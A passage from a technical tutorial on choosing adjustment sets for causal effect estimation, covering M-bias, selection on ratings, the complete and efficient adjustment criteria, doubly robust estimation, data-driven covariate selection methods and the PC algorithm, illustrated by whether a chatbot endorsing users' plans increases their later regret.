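which looks like the letter M if the two causes are drawn at the top. Reminders are a collider, so the path is closed and the raw comparison is correct. Among users with reminders, however, those who aren't cheerful are more likely to be in debt. Controlling for reminders would therefore make endorsement look protective. This is M-bias.

Statisticians have argued about how much this matters. Pearl and others presented the M-shaped graph as a counterexample to the policy of controlling for every pretreatment variable. According to Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022), in *Confounder Selection*, Donald Rubin, who developed much of the potential-outcomes framework, defended the policy by replying that he could not think of a credible situation in which he would knowingly leave a pretreatment variable unbalanced between the groups. Ding and Miratrix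 (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out the size of the bias when all relationships are linear and the treatment has no effect. With every variable measured in standard deviations and the four arrows having strengths a, b, c and d, where a and b are the two on the treatment's side, the bias is

−abcd / (1 − (ab)²).

If all four are 0.3, that is about −0.008 standard deviations, which few studies could detect. The M-shape also requires the two hidden causes to be independent, and small correlations between them favour adjustment. If their correlation is 0.2, and a, b and c are also 0.2, leaving out the collider gives a bias 1.4 times as large as including it.

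If evaluators are unsure whether a pretreatment variable is a confounder or a collider of this kind, controlling for it will usually do less harm than leaving it out. Ding and Miratrix found that the bias from controlling for a collider becomes serious when the relationships are nearly deterministic, which they consider rare in the social sciences. Such relationships may be more common in a company's logs, where software calculates many variables from others. An "engagement score" computed from data that evaluators never receive could be a collider that its causes almost completely determine.

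Adjustment is harder when the collider is also a confounder. Suppose cheerfulness (C) and debt (D) both make users commit to a plan sooner, while commitment (Z) still affects both endorsement (X) and regret (Y). Controlling for commitment is necessary to block X ← Z → Y, but it opens X ← C → Z ← D → Y. It is therefore valid only if the evaluator also controls for cheerfulness or debt. If the logs contain neither, the estimate is biased whether or not the evaluator controls for commitment. Cinelli and colleagues point out that the evaluator can't tell from the graph which bias is larger, and so has to assume limits on the strength of the arrows and do a sensitivity analysis.

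### Analysing only rated conversations

An analyst who uses only rated conversations can make the same mistake as one who studies only returning users. Suppose the app asks for a rating after 30 days, and the evaluator has only the rated conversations. Let endorsement and regret be independent fair coins, so endorsement has no effect at all. Users rate a conversation with probability 0.1 if it involved neither endorsement nor regret, and 0.5 otherwise, since people who are pleased or annoyed have more reason to respond. Out of 4,000 conversations, the file would contain:

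| | Rated, with regret | Rated, without regret | Regret among rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Neutral reply | 500 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 83% |

Endorsement appears to reduce regret by 33 points, but the file is missing 900 of the 1,000 users who got a neutral reply and were content with their decision.

If the evaluator knew the rating probabilities, they could count each rated conversation 1/0.5 = 2 or 1/0.1 = 10 times, which would restore the original 1,000 in every cell. But the ratings file doesn't contain these probabilities, so the evaluator would have to estimate them by finding out how often regretful and contented users leave no rating, for instance by surveying a random sample of all users.

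Ratings are less of a problem if regret doesn't influence who gives them. *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) describes Correa and colleagues' extension of backdoor adjustment, which also requires the outcome to be independent of selection given the treatment and the controls. If only commitment and endorsement influenced who rates, the rated conversations would give the right values of P(y | x, z). They would still contain the wrong mix of committed and uncommitted users, so P(z) would have to come from the full logs. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) describes combining a selected sample with data on the whole population in this way. In the example above, regret itself prompts ratings, so no choice of controls satisfies the condition.

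The one partial exception is when regret is the only thing that influences rating. An effect of zero then remains zero in the rated sample, as Cinelli and colleagues note, but any other effect is estimated incorrectly. Suppose the company had randomised endorsement, the true probabilities of regret were 21% and 16%, and half of regretful users left a rating, compared with a tenth of the others. Regret among rated conversations would be 57% and 49%, a gap of 8 points instead of 5.

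### The complete adjustment criterion

The backdoor criterion is sufficient, but some sets that fail it also give the right answer. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, found the exact condition. For a single treatment, Z is a valid adjustment set if and only if

- no variable in Z lies on a causal path from X to Y (Y included), or is an effect of a variable that does, X itself aside;
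- Z blocks every non-causal path between X and Y.

If a set fails either condition, there is some distribution that fits the graph and for which the adjustment formula gives the wrong answer.

The complete criterion allows controlling for effects of the treatment that have nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose endorsement leads users to save the reply, and saving it doesn't affect regret. The backdoor criterion rules out controlling for saving, but the complete criterion allows it.

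This matters less than one might expect, because removing all effects of X from a valid set leaves another valid set, as Guo and Zhao (2023), in *Confounder Selection via Iterative Graph Expansion*, explain. With data on everybody, an evaluator who finds no set that satisfies the backdoor criterion will therefore not find one by using the complete criterion. But controlling for an effect of the treatment can help when the sample is selected. Suppose the app reminds users who saved a reply to fill in the day-30 survey, and that distressed users answer less often and regret more. Analysing only those who answered opens the path

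endorsement → saved → answered ← distress → regret.

Controlling for whether the user saved the reply closes it again, and the evaluator can estimate the effect among the users who answered.

Perković, Textor and colleagues (2018) showed in *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* that if any valid set exists, you can build one by taking all direct and indirect causes of X or Y, then removing X, Y and any variables the first condition forbids. Their free software, dagitty, lists all the valid sets for a given graph, so nobody has to check the paths by hand. The criterion also applies to graphs that an algorithm has only partly recovered from data.

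Sometimes no valid set exists but the effect is still identified. If distress is hidden and affects both endorsement and regret, no observed variable blocks that backdoor path. Front-door adjustment, which Pearl introduced in the same paper, estimates the effect in two steps through a mediator, here going ahead (A). The mediator must lie on every causal path from X to Y, no backdoor path from X to A may be open, and X must block every backdoor path from A to Y. Then

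P(y | do(x)) = Σ_a P(a | x) Σ_x′ P(y | a, x′) P(x′).

If endorsement raises the share of users who go ahead from 40% to 60%, and going ahead raises regret by 25 points among users who received the same kind of reply, then endorsement raises regret by 0.2 × 25 = 5 points. Pearl illustrated the method with smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, where a hidden gene might cause both the smoking and the cancer. The method requires that the hidden confounder does not directly affect the mediator, which is hard to believe in the chatbot case, since distress probably affects whether people go ahead.

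### Choosing a valid set for precision

In the graph with cheerfulness and debt, the evaluator can validly adjust for commitment and either of those variables, but adjusting for debt gives the more precise estimate. Debt predicts regret, so controlling for it removes noise from the outcome, whereas controlling for cheerfulness, which predicts endorsement, leaves less variation in endorsement from which to estimate the effect.

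The loss of precision can be large. Suppose the chatbot endorses half of all plans, but the probability of endorsement is either 5% or 95% depending on a feature of the user's wording. Controlling for that feature reduces the variance of endorsement from 0.25 to 0.0475. In a linear regression, this makes the standard error 2.3 times as large, which is like discarding four fifths of the conversations. If the wording lies on no backdoor path, controlling for it doesn't reduce confounding bias.

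*Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) turned this intuition into a rule for linear models. The rule is to adjust for the direct causes of the outcome and of every mediator, excluding the treatment, the mediators and anything the mediators affect. If any valid adjustment set exists, this one is valid, and in large samples no other valid set gives a smaller variance. Witte, Henckel and colleagues (2020) report in *On Efficient Adjustment in Causal Graphs* that the rule also holds for a broad class of methods that don't assume linearity. They illustrate it with a graph of twelve early symptoms of schizophrenia. To estimate the effect of alienation on delusional thinking, an analyst could validly control for alienation's direct causes, affective flattening and social anxiety. Controlling instead for active isolation and cognitive derailment, which are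 closer to the outcome, gives a more precise estimate. The guarantee assumes that the data contain every variable in the graph.

### Three ways to compute the estimate

The adjustment formula is simple arithmetic when there is one yes/no control variable, but with 30 control variables, most combinations of values occur once or never in the data, so the evaluator has to use a statistical model.

Regression models the outcome, here the probability of regret, with a fitted function m(x, z). The evaluator uses it to predict regret for all 10,000 conversations, first as if each had received endorsement and then as if none had, and compares the two averages. If the true relationships are linear, this difference is the coefficient on X. Perković and colleagues warn against reading the other coefficients in the same way. In the chatbot data, the coefficient on commitment is 15 points, but if nothing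 confounds commitment and regret, the total effect of commitment is 17.5 points (28.75% against 11.25%). The coefficient is smaller because the regression holds endorsement fixed, which leaves out the effect commitment has by increasing endorsement.

In inverse-probability weighting, the evaluator models the treatment by estimating the propensity score e(z), the probability of endorsement given z. Each conversation is then weighted by one divided by the probability of the reply it received. The 3,000 endorsed conversations with committed users each have a weight of 1/0.75 = 1.33 and so represent 4,000 conversations. The 1,500 with uncommitted users each have a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and represent 6,000. The weighted group has the same mix of users as the whole population, and its rate of regret is (900/0.75 + 225/0.25) / 10,000 = 21%, which agrees with the adjustment formula. However, the weights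 can become very large. If the chatbot endorses the plans of some type of user only 1% of the time, each such endorsement has a weight of 100, and a handful of users can determine the result.

Doubly robust estimation uses both models. It starts from the regression's predictions and corrects them using the weighted prediction errors. The estimated probability of regret under endorsement is the average, over all conversations, of

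m(1, zᵢ) + (xᵢ / e(zᵢ)) × (yᵢ − m(1, zᵢ)).

Suppose the evaluator's regression ignores commitment and predicts 25% regret for every endorsed conversation. Among users who received endorsement, the committed ones had 150 more regrets than predicted and the uncommitted ones had 150 fewer. After weighting, these errors become +200 and −600. Their sum, divided by 10,000 conversations, is −4 percentage points, which corrects the estimate from 25% to 21%. If instead the regression is right and the propensity model is wrong, the errors average zero within each group, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate is therefore right in large samples if either model is right.

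This also makes it easier to use machine learning for the two models, since small errors in one matter less when the other is nearly right. Double machine learning usually fits the models on one part of the data and applies them to another, so that overfitting doesn't bias the result. All three methods still require a valid adjustment set. If distress is a hidden confounder, both models omit it, and all three methods converge on the same wrong estimate.

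### Controlling for all known causes

According to Guo and Zhao, to draw a complete causal graph the analyst must think of every relevant variable, observed or not, decide how they all affect one another, and understand how a graph represents those assumptions. In *A new criterion for confounder selection*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2011) proposed a rule that requires much less knowledge. The analyst controls for every pretreatment variable that is a direct or indirect cause of the treatment, the outcome, or both.

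The rule leaves out the reminders in the M-shaped graph, because they cause neither endorsement nor regret. It also does better than the common policy of controlling only for variables that cause both. Suppose hidden impulsiveness makes users describe their plans persuasively, which leads to endorsement, and also gets them into debt, which leads to regret. An analyst looking for common causes would ignore debt because it doesn't cause endorsement, but controlling for it blocks the backdoor path.

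VanderWeele and Shpitser proved that the rule produces a valid adjustment set whenever some subset of the measured variables is valid. Guo and colleagues also assume faithfulness when they state the result. If the rule failed, a backdoor path would still be open. Any collider on that path must be a cause of the treatment or the outcome, or have an effect that is, since otherwise the rule would not have opened the path there. Every other variable on the path is then also a cause of the treatment or the outcome. If any of these other variables had been measured, the rule would have included it, and adjusting for it would have blocked the path. They must therefore all be unmeasured, so no set of measured variables could have been valid.

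VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, later made two amendments. The first is to leave out instruments, which are variables that affect the treatment and have no other connection with the outcome, such as a fault that randomly sends some messages to an older, more flattering model. If a hidden confounder remains, controlling for an instrument increases the resulting bias, because it removes harmless variation in the treatment and leaves the confounded part. In a linear model, controlling for an instrument that explains half the variation in endorsement doubles the bias. The second amendment is to include proxies for hidden common causes, such as a crude yes/no flag for commitment. This usually, but not always, reduces the bias. A proxy for something that affects only the treatment or only the outcome is riskier, since it could be the collider in an M-shaped graph.

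The rule's weak point is the condition that some measured subset is valid. If distress affects both endorsement and regret and the logs contain no trace of it, the condition is false, but the rule still produces a list of controls. Guo and colleagues note that the bias can then be larger than if the analyst had controlled for every pretreatment variable. Guo and Zhao add that checking the condition can be as hard as choosing the confounders.

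In their own procedure, the evaluator supplies the graph a piece at a time. The evaluator starts with only the treatment and the outcome and identifies variables that would remove the immediate confounding between them. If the evaluator names commitment, the next step is to do the same for commitment and regret, where the answer might be debt, and for commitment and endorsement. This continues until the procedure finds a valid set, here commitment and debt, or the evaluator's answers imply that none exists. The evaluator never has to say how the control variables affect one another, but still has to recognise what confounds each pair.

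## Finding an adjustment set by independence tests without a graph

VanderWeele and Shpitser's rule works only if some set of the measured variables is valid, and Guo and Zhao's procedure needs an evaluator who can recognise what confounds each pair of variables. Entner, Hoyer and Spirtes (2013), in *Data-Driven Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Estimation of Causal Effects*, showed that independence tests can sometimes supply this knowledge instead. Their method starts from a treatment, an outcome and a list of pretreatment variables, and gives one of three answers:

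- the treatment affects the outcome, and a particular set of variables is valid for estimating the effect;
- the treatment has no effect on the outcome;
- independence tests on these variables cannot settle the question.

### Rules R1 and R2

The method assumes that the outcome does not affect the treatment and that neither affects any of the other variables (the pretreatment assumption). It also assumes the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and a graph without loops. It does not assume that the data contain every confounder or that the relationships have a particular form, such as linear.

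R1 concerns a pretreatment variable V, the anchor variable, and a set Z of other pretreatment variables, which may be empty. Suppose that

- V and Y are dependent given Z, and
- V and Y are independent given Z and X.

Then X affects Y, and Z is a valid adjustment set.

R2 identifies the absence of an effect. X does not affect Y if, for some set Z of pretreatment variables, either

- X and Y are independent given Z, or
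- some other pretreatment variable V is dependent on X given Z, but independent of Y given Z.

The proof of R1 takes five steps.

1. V and Y are dependent given Z, so some path between them is open given Z.
2. V and Y are independent once we also control for X, so by faithfulness controlling for X must close that path. Controlling for a variable can close a path only if the variable is a non-collider on it. So X lies on the path, and at least one of the path's arrows points out of X.
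3. The arrow on V's side of X cannot point out of X. If it did, following the arrows towards V would lead either to V itself or to a collider. V can't be an effect of X. A collider on an open path must be in Z or affect something in Z, so Z would contain an effect of X, which the pretreatment assumption also rules out. The path therefore enters X from V's side and leaves it towards Y.
4. By the same reasoning, there is no collider between X and Y on this path. That stretch is therefore X → … → Y, and X affects Y.
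5. Now suppose Z left some backdoor path between X and Y open. Join it to the stretch from V to X. Both have an arrow into X, so X is a collider on the joined path, and controlling for X opens it. V and Y would then be dependent given Z and X, but the test found them independent. So Z blocks every backdoor path, and since it contains no effect of X, it satisfies the backdoor criterion.

(The two stretches in step 5 may cross before they reach X. In that case, a path that switches from one to the other at a crossing is open, although it takes a few more lines to show this.)

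A test on observed variables can reveal a hidden confounder. Suppose an anchor makes endorsement more likely, and so does the user's unrecorded distress. If a user received endorsement without the anchor, distress is a more likely explanation. Among endorsed users, the anchor is therefore associated with distress, and if distress also causes regret, the anchor is associated with regret.

R2 rests on similar reasoning. Pretreatment variables can't lie on a causal path from X to Y, so controlling for them can't hide an effect. If X and Y are independent given such variables, faithfulness implies that X has no effect on Y. The version of the rule with an anchor works even if a hidden variable confounds X and Y. If V is associated with X, and X affected Y, V would also be associated with Y. So if a new model version endorses far more plans, but regret is equally common under both versions, R2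 implies that endorsement doesn't cause regret, however strongly the two are associated in the logs. This conclusion would be wrong if the new version also gave more warnings that prevented exactly as much regret as the endorsements caused, but faithfulness assumes that such exact cancellation doesn't occur.

### When the tests cannot decide

Entner and colleagues proved that the two rules are complete. If neither rule applies for any choice of V and Z, then there is a graph in which X affects Y and another in which it doesn't, and both imply the same independences among the observed variables. In that case, no procedure can determine whether X affects Y using independence tests alone. Other information might help, such as knowledge of how the system works or data from several settings.

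Even when we know there is an effect, two graphs can imply the same independences but require different adjustments. Suppose the logs contain only endorsement, regret and one pretreatment variable C. In one graph, C affects both endorsement and regret, so the evaluator must control for it. In the other, as with the reminders in the M-shaped graph, one hidden cause affects C and endorsement and another affects C and regret, so the evaluator must not control for C. In both graphs, any two of the three variables are dependent, whether or not we control for the third. The evaluator therefore can't use independence tests to determine whether the valid adjustment set is {C} or the empty set.

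Adding a variable V that directly affects only endorsement distinguishes the two graphs. If C is a confounder, V and regret are independent given endorsement and C, but dependent given endorsement alone. If C is the collider, they are independent given endorsement alone, but dependent given endorsement and C. R1 therefore selects the right adjustment set in both cases, and the evaluator doesn't need to know whether C is a confounder or a collider.

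### A model version as the anchor

Suppose the company runs two versions of its chatbot and assigns half the users to each, independently of their commitment. The newer version endorses 90% of committed users' plans and 40% of uncommitted users' plans. The older version endorses 60% and 10%. The averages are 75% and 25%, as in the 10,000 conversations we analysed with the backdoor formula, so these can be the same conversations with one more column. Endorsement still raises regret by 5 percentage points in both groups. Regret is then distributed as follows:

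| | Newer version | Older version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 29.5% | 28% | 1.5 points |
| Uncommitted | 12% | 10.5% | 1.5 points |

Within each group, the version changes the endorsement rate by 30 points, which changes regret by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. Version and regret are therefore dependent given commitment. They are independent given both commitment and endorsement, because the regret rate is the same under either version in all four combinations of the two. For example, committed users who received endorsement regret their decision 30% of the time under either version. By R1, endorsement affects regret and {commitment} is a valid adjustment set. The evaluator can therefore report the 5-point effect without assuming that commitment is the only confounder.

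The empty set fails the test, as it should. Look only at users who received endorsement, and ignore commitment:

| | Share who are committed | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by the newer version | 60% | 24% |
| Endorsed by the older version | 80% | 27% |

The older version endorses less readily, so the users whose plans it endorses are more often committed. Version and regret are therefore dependent given endorsement alone. Hidden distress would produce a similar dependence that would remain after controlling for commitment. In that case no available adjustment set would pass, and the evaluator would learn that the tests can't identify the effect.

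The method is weakest at detecting the 1.5-point difference. With 10,000 conversations, the expected z-score of this difference (the difference divided by its standard error) is about 2.1, barely above the usual threshold of 1.96, so a test would miss it in more than 40% of samples. The raw association between endorsement and regret is far stronger, but R1 depends on the effect of the version, which is small because most users would have received the same kind of reply from either version.

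New versions also tend to change more than one behaviour. If the newer version adds longer lists of next steps, and these lists cause regret, then endorsed users with the same commitment will regret their decisions at different rates under the two versions. {Commitment} then correctly fails the test, because version is now a confounder. Controlling for both commitment and version would give the right answer, but the evaluator can't show this using R1 with version as the anchor, because the adjustment set can't include the anchor. The evaluator would need another anchor, such as a filter that blocks endorsements for a randomly chosen group of users. An anchor doesn't have to cause the treatment; it can share a hidden cause with it instead.

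### Finding the other valid sets

R1 finds at least one valid set whenever independence tests can identify a nonzero effect, but it may miss others. LaPlante, Triantafillou and Perković (2025), in *Data-Driven Adjustment for Multiple Treatments*, give an example in which R1 finds only the empty set, although controlling for another variable would also be valid and would give a more precise estimate. They suggest starting from a set Z that passed R1 and testing whether the evaluator can add further pretreatment variables T. The enlarged set is also valid if either of these holds:

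- T is independent of X given Z, in which case adding T usually makes the estimate more precise;
- T is independent of Y given Z and X, in which case adding T usually makes it less precise.

Debt would meet the first condition if it affected regret and had no connection with endorsement. The model version meets the second condition, so controlling for it adds no bias but is wasteful.

LaPlante and colleagues also extend R1 to several treatments. An evaluator could use this to study endorsement together with the list of next steps in the same reply. The treatments are placed in causal order, and each needs an anchor that is dependent on the outcome given Z and the earlier treatments, but independent of it once the evaluator also controls for that treatment. All the control variables must precede all the treatments, so the extension can't be used to estimate the effect of several months of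 endorsement, where regret can come between one treatment and the next.

### Errors and the cost of an exhaustive search

The theorems assume that every independence test result is correct. With a finite sample, some results will be wrong, and the rules may then produce an estimate even though no valid adjustment set exists.

Passing the tests therefore doesn't prove that a set is valid for adjustment. With 10 covariates there are 5,120 combinations to test (10 possible anchors times 2⁹ sets of the others), and a mistaken result for just one can be enough to produce an estimate. The results of such searches also vary a lot. Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar found large standard deviations in their simulations and point out that Entner and colleagues did too (*Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation*, 2026).

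The number of combinations also grows very quickly, from 16 billion with 30 covariates to about 6 × 10³¹ with 100, so nobody can search them all. One response is to first learn a graph of all the variables with an algorithm such as FCI, which allows for hidden confounders. Several newer methods keep the idea behind R1 but search only variables close to the treatment or the outcome.

### Methods that search locally

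CEELS (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) looks for a variable that causes the treatment or shares a hidden cause with it, but has neither relation to the outcome. It then searches nearby variables for adjustment sets that pass the independence tests. *Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that CEELS can miss valid sets. In one of the paper's graphs the required variable doesn't exist, and in another it exists but CEELS still finds no valid set. An exhaustive search finds a valid set in both graphs.

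Li and colleagues' own method, LSAS, uses Markov blankets. The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest uninformative about it. Li and colleagues proved that, with pretreatment covariates, if a valid adjustment set exists, the outcome's Markov blanket contains one. LSAS therefore takes its candidate adjustment sets from the outcome's blanket, and it takes its candidate anchors from the treatment's. If each blanket contains 10 covariates, LSAS has to check at most 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 combinations of an anchor and an adjustment set, even if the data contain 100 covariates. Like the original rules, LSAS is complete.

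The saving depends on finding the Markov blankets correctly. The algorithm that Li and colleagues use tests each variable's relation to the target while controlling for all the others. This is manageable in their simulations, where relationships are linear and the noise is normally distributed. With dozens of yes/no variables from a chat log, few conversations would share the same values for every control variable, so the evaluator would have to rely on a statistical model to run the test.

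#### If some variables come after the treatment

Both methods require every covariate to be pretreatment, and breaking this requirement can lead to wrong conclusions that neither test reveals. Suppose the evaluator includes whether people go ahead with the plan (A) as a covariate, and endorsement affects regret only by making people go ahead. Given commitment and A, the model version is still related to endorsement but no longer related to regret. R2 then falsely implies that endorsement has no effect on regret. If endorsement also affects regret in some other way, {commitment, A} passes R1, and adjusting for this set removes the part of the effect that passes through A.

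Maasch, Pan and colleagues (2023) try to avoid this problem in *Local Discovery by Partitioning*. Their method, LDP, sorts the variables into groups by their relation to treatment and outcome, such as confounders, instruments and effects of the treatment, and then adjusts for the confounders. The number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of variables, and most tests control for only one or two variables, which makes them more reliable. However, LDP needs at least one variable that is related to the outcome but not to the treatment. It also needs instruments, and every confounder must be independent of at least one of them. Finally, LDP checks whether some instrument is independent of the outcome given the treatment and the chosen confounders, which is the same independence that R1 requires of an anchor. If the check fails, LDP warns the user that it found no valid set.

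The check worked well in simulations. Maasch and colleagues hid one variable at a time in an 18-variable graph and drew 50,000 samples for each dataset. Valid adjustment sets still existed in 600 of these datasets, and LDP returned one in 99.5% of them. When they hid two or three variables and gave LDP perfect independence tests, it sometimes failed to find a valid set that existed, but it always gave a warning when this happened.

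*Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LCS, a method that is complete without the pretreatment assumption. LCS searches the treatment's Markov blanket instead of the outcome's, because everything close to the outcome may be a mediator when the data can include variables that come after the treatment. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome's blanket contains just two variables, both on a causal path from the treatment, but the treatment's blanket contains a valid adjustment set. LCS first learns the links around the treatment, excludes any variable that might be an effect of it, and then applies a version of R1. A further rule covers some cases where the same variable would have to be both anchor and control. LCS still assumes faithfulness and a graph without loops, and its guarantees also require perfect tests.

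#### Results on real data

With perfect independence tests, all five methods are sound, meaning every set they return is valid. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a well-known job-training dataset of 2,936 people, which combines participants in a training experiment with people from a general household survey. The experiment gives a benchmark for the programme's effect, an $886 increase in participants' earnings.

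| Method | Complete? | Needs pretreatment covariates? | Estimated effect | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entner and colleagues | Yes | Yes | $931 | 1,732 |
| CEELS | No | Yes | $683 | 183 |
| LSAS | Yes | Yes | $989 | 176 |
| LDP | No | No | −$13,598 | 61 |
| LCS | Yes | No | $855 | 303 |

LDP's estimate would mean that the training drastically reduced participants' earnings. A likely explanation is that the adjustment set omitted variables that distinguish disadvantaged trainees from ordinary earners in the survey. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to unstable selection of the set. Either way, a method whose output is nearly always valid in simulations can fail badly on real data, and an evaluator without a benchmark might not notice a smaller error. The ranking of the other methods is less informative because their errors were close ($31 for LCS and $45 for the exhaustive search)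 and the benchmark is itself an estimate from a limited number of people.

Researchers in this field also often use a dataset of 4,642 births in Pennsylvania, with the mother's smoking as the treatment and the baby's weight as the outcome. The reference range for the effect is a reduction of 200 to 250 grams. Li and colleagues found that LSAS and the exhaustive search gave estimates within this range, but CEELS and LDP did not. LSAS needed 158 tests, LDP 266 and CEELS 1,284. When Liu and colleagues added a variable affected by the treatment, LCS came closest to the range.

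This is weaker evidence than the job-training result because the reference range comes from an earlier observational analysis that adjusted for measured covariates. If that analysis missed a confounder, a method could match its range and still be wrong. The comparison does show that the local methods can reach roughly the conventional answer without a researcher choosing the controls.

### Feedback loops among the covariates

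The original proof of R1 assumes a graph without loops, but people's circumstances often affect each other in both directions. For example, debt causes distress, and distress makes it harder to manage money. If the log has only one measurement of each, taken before the conversation, adding dates to the variables doesn't remove the loop, because the measurements summarise months of debt and distress affecting each other.

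Garcez Vicente and colleagues proved in May 2026 that R1 and R2 remain sound and complete when pretreatment covariates form loops, so the evaluator doesn't need to know whether there are any. In graphs with loops, d-separation needs a modification called σ-separation, under which controlling for a non-collider closes a path only if one of the path's arrows out of that variable leads outside its loop. The proof replaces each loop with loop-free links between all its variables, and adds arrows so that anything that affected one of these variables affects them all. The new graph implies the same independences as the old one. Since R1 and R2 use only independences, they give the same answers for both graphs, and the known results for graphs without loops carry over.

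The result requires that the equations describing the variables always have exactly one solution, even with loops, and that a form of faithfulness suited to σ-separation holds. In simulations with 8 to 250 variables, the estimates improved with larger samples, and the errors were smaller with loops than without. Garcez Vicente and colleagues leave the reason for the smaller errors to future work.

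Garcez Vicente and colleagues prove that R1 is unsound when the treatment is part of a loop. If endorsement and some covariate affect each other, that covariate is an effect of endorsement, and R1 can accept a set that contains it. Their theorem also assumes that the outcome affects nothing else in the graph, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that learns of a user's regret and endorses less afterwards. In that case, the evaluator has to date the variables and analyse one reply at a time.

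### What one known cause of the treatment adds

A set that fails R1 may still be valid, because the anchor might have its own connection with the outcome. Suppose one hidden variable affects the anchor and endorsement, another affects the anchor and regret, and nothing confounds endorsement and regret. The empty set is then valid, because the anchor is a collider on the only backdoor path. But the anchor and regret are dependent given endorsement, so the empty set fails the test.

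Shah, Shanmugam and Ahuja (2021), in *Finding Valid Adjustments under Non-ignorability with Minimal DAG Knowledge*, showed that this can't happen if the evaluator knows that the anchor is a direct cause of the treatment. With pretreatment covariates and faithfulness, a set Z that excludes V then satisfies the backdoor criterion if and only if

V and Y are independent given Z and X.

A failed test now proves that Z is invalid. Suppose V and Y are dependent given Z and X, so that some path between them is open. If the path doesn't pass through X, adding X ← V at the start makes it a backdoor path from X to Y that is open given Z. If it does pass through X, then X must be a collider on it, since we are controlling for X, and the part from X to Y is an open backdoor path.

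A chatbot company usually knows some direct causes of endorsement because its engineers built them. This knowledge also lets the evaluator skip the weakest test in the example. R1 requires evidence that the version is associated with regret given commitment, which had an expected z-score of 2.1. That association was needed to show that the version is connected with endorsement and that endorsement affects regret. The connection is now known and is easy to confirm, since a 30-point difference in endorsement gives a z-score of about 37 in the same 10,000 conversations. The evaluator can then estimate the effect with any set that passes the remaining independence test, even if the effect turns out to be zero. That test can still miss a dependence if the sample is too small.

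Shah and colleagues tried their method on the Pennsylvania births, using the mother's age as the known cause of smoking. Their estimates of the reduction in birth weight fell within the reference range of 200 to 250 grams, whereas regression on all the covariates gave a smaller reduction. But age may well affect birth weight by routes other than smoking. If it does, no adjustment set that leaves out age is valid, and every set should have failed the test. Some sets passed, so either these other routes have little effect or the test failed to detect them.

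Their method can't help if the data contain no direct cause of the treatment, as in the M-shaped graph. If a hidden confounder leaves no valid adjustment set, it may help to know every variable the treatment directly affects. Shah, Shanmugam and Kocaoglu, in *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge*, use independence tests to justify a form of front-door adjustment when the evaluator has that knowledge.

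### What the evaluator must still know

With these methods, the evaluator doesn't have to know how the covariates affect each other, or list the hidden variables. They do still have to know, or assume, the following:

- The outcome does not affect the treatment. For every method here except LDP and LCS, the covariates must also be unaffected by both. Timestamps usually settle this, provided that the evaluator computes each variable as it stood before the reply.
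- No feedback loop includes the treatment or the outcome.
- The data contain a usable anchor. Tests can recognise one but can't create it, so an auditor should ask for model versions, experiment flags and filter settings even if they seem to have nothing to do with regret.
- Influences do not cancel out. A model update that changes several behaviours at once makes this harder to believe.
- The treatment and outcome did not determine which conversations are in the data. If both endorsement and regret prompt users to leave ratings, {commitment} can still pass R1 among the rated conversations, and the estimate will be wrong.
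- There is overlap. A set can pass every test without it.
- The sample is large enough for the tests to detect the dependences that matter, including the ones that would have ruled out an invalid set.

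## Learning the causal graph from data and then adjusting

An evaluator can also use independence tests to learn a graph of all the variables, and then choose an adjustment set from it as they would from a graph drawn by an expert. This usually takes more work than finding a single adjustment set, and an error in one part of the graph can spread to other parts, but the evaluator can use the same graph to answer many causal questions.

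### The PC algorithm on four variables

The best-known method is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991 and named after their first names. Like R1 and R2, it assumes faithfulness, but it also assumes that there are no hidden confounders.

Suppose the evaluator runs PC on four columns of the 10,000 conversations: model version (V), commitment (Z), endorsement (X) and regret (Y). In the true graph, version and commitment affect endorsement, and commitment and endorsement affect regret. If every test gives the right result, PC works as follows.

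1. Link every pair of variables, which gives six links without directions.
2. Test each pair without controlling for anything. The company assigned versions independently of commitment, so PC deletes the link V–Z. It also records that it needed no control variables to do so.
3. Test the remaining pairs again, controlling for one variable and then for two. The control variables must still have a link to one of the pair. Version and regret are independent given endorsement and commitment, so PC deletes V–Y and records the set {X, Z}. The links V–X, Z–X, X–Y and Z–Y remain.
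4. Look for colliders. V and Z have no link to each other, but both have a link to X. If X were the middle of a chain or fork between them, they would be dependent until PC controlled for X. They were independent without any controls, so X must be a collider: V → X ← Z.
5. Work out which other directions follow. V and Y also have no link to each other and both have a link to X, but the set that made them independent contains X, so X is not a collider between them. One arrow already points from V into X, so the other must point out of it: X → Y. Now Z → X → Y, and an arrow from Y to Z would create a loop, so Z → Y.

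PC has recovered the whole graph without any timestamps. The backdoor criterion then selects {commitment}, which gives the familiar effect of 5 percentage points.

### One link without a direction, two estimates

If debt (D) replaces the version, and debt affects regret but has no connection with endorsement or commitment, PC deletes D–X and D–Z and finds the colliders D → Y ← X and D → Y ← Z. No rule gives a direction to the remaining link, between commitment and endorsement. The graphs with Z → X and X → Z are Markov equivalent, so more data would not help. PC therefore returns a partly oriented graph, in which an arrow appears only if every graph in the equivalence class contains it.

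If the company measured commitment before the reply, the timestamps settle the direction. But suppose the company calculated the commitment score from the whole session, so that the reply may have influenced it. Marloes Maathuis, Markus Kalisch and Peter Bühlmann introduced a method for such cases in 2009, called IDA (intervention calculus when the directed acyclic graph is absent). It computes the effect under each possibility:

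- If Z → X, commitment is a confounder. Adjusting for it gives 21% − 16% = 5 points.
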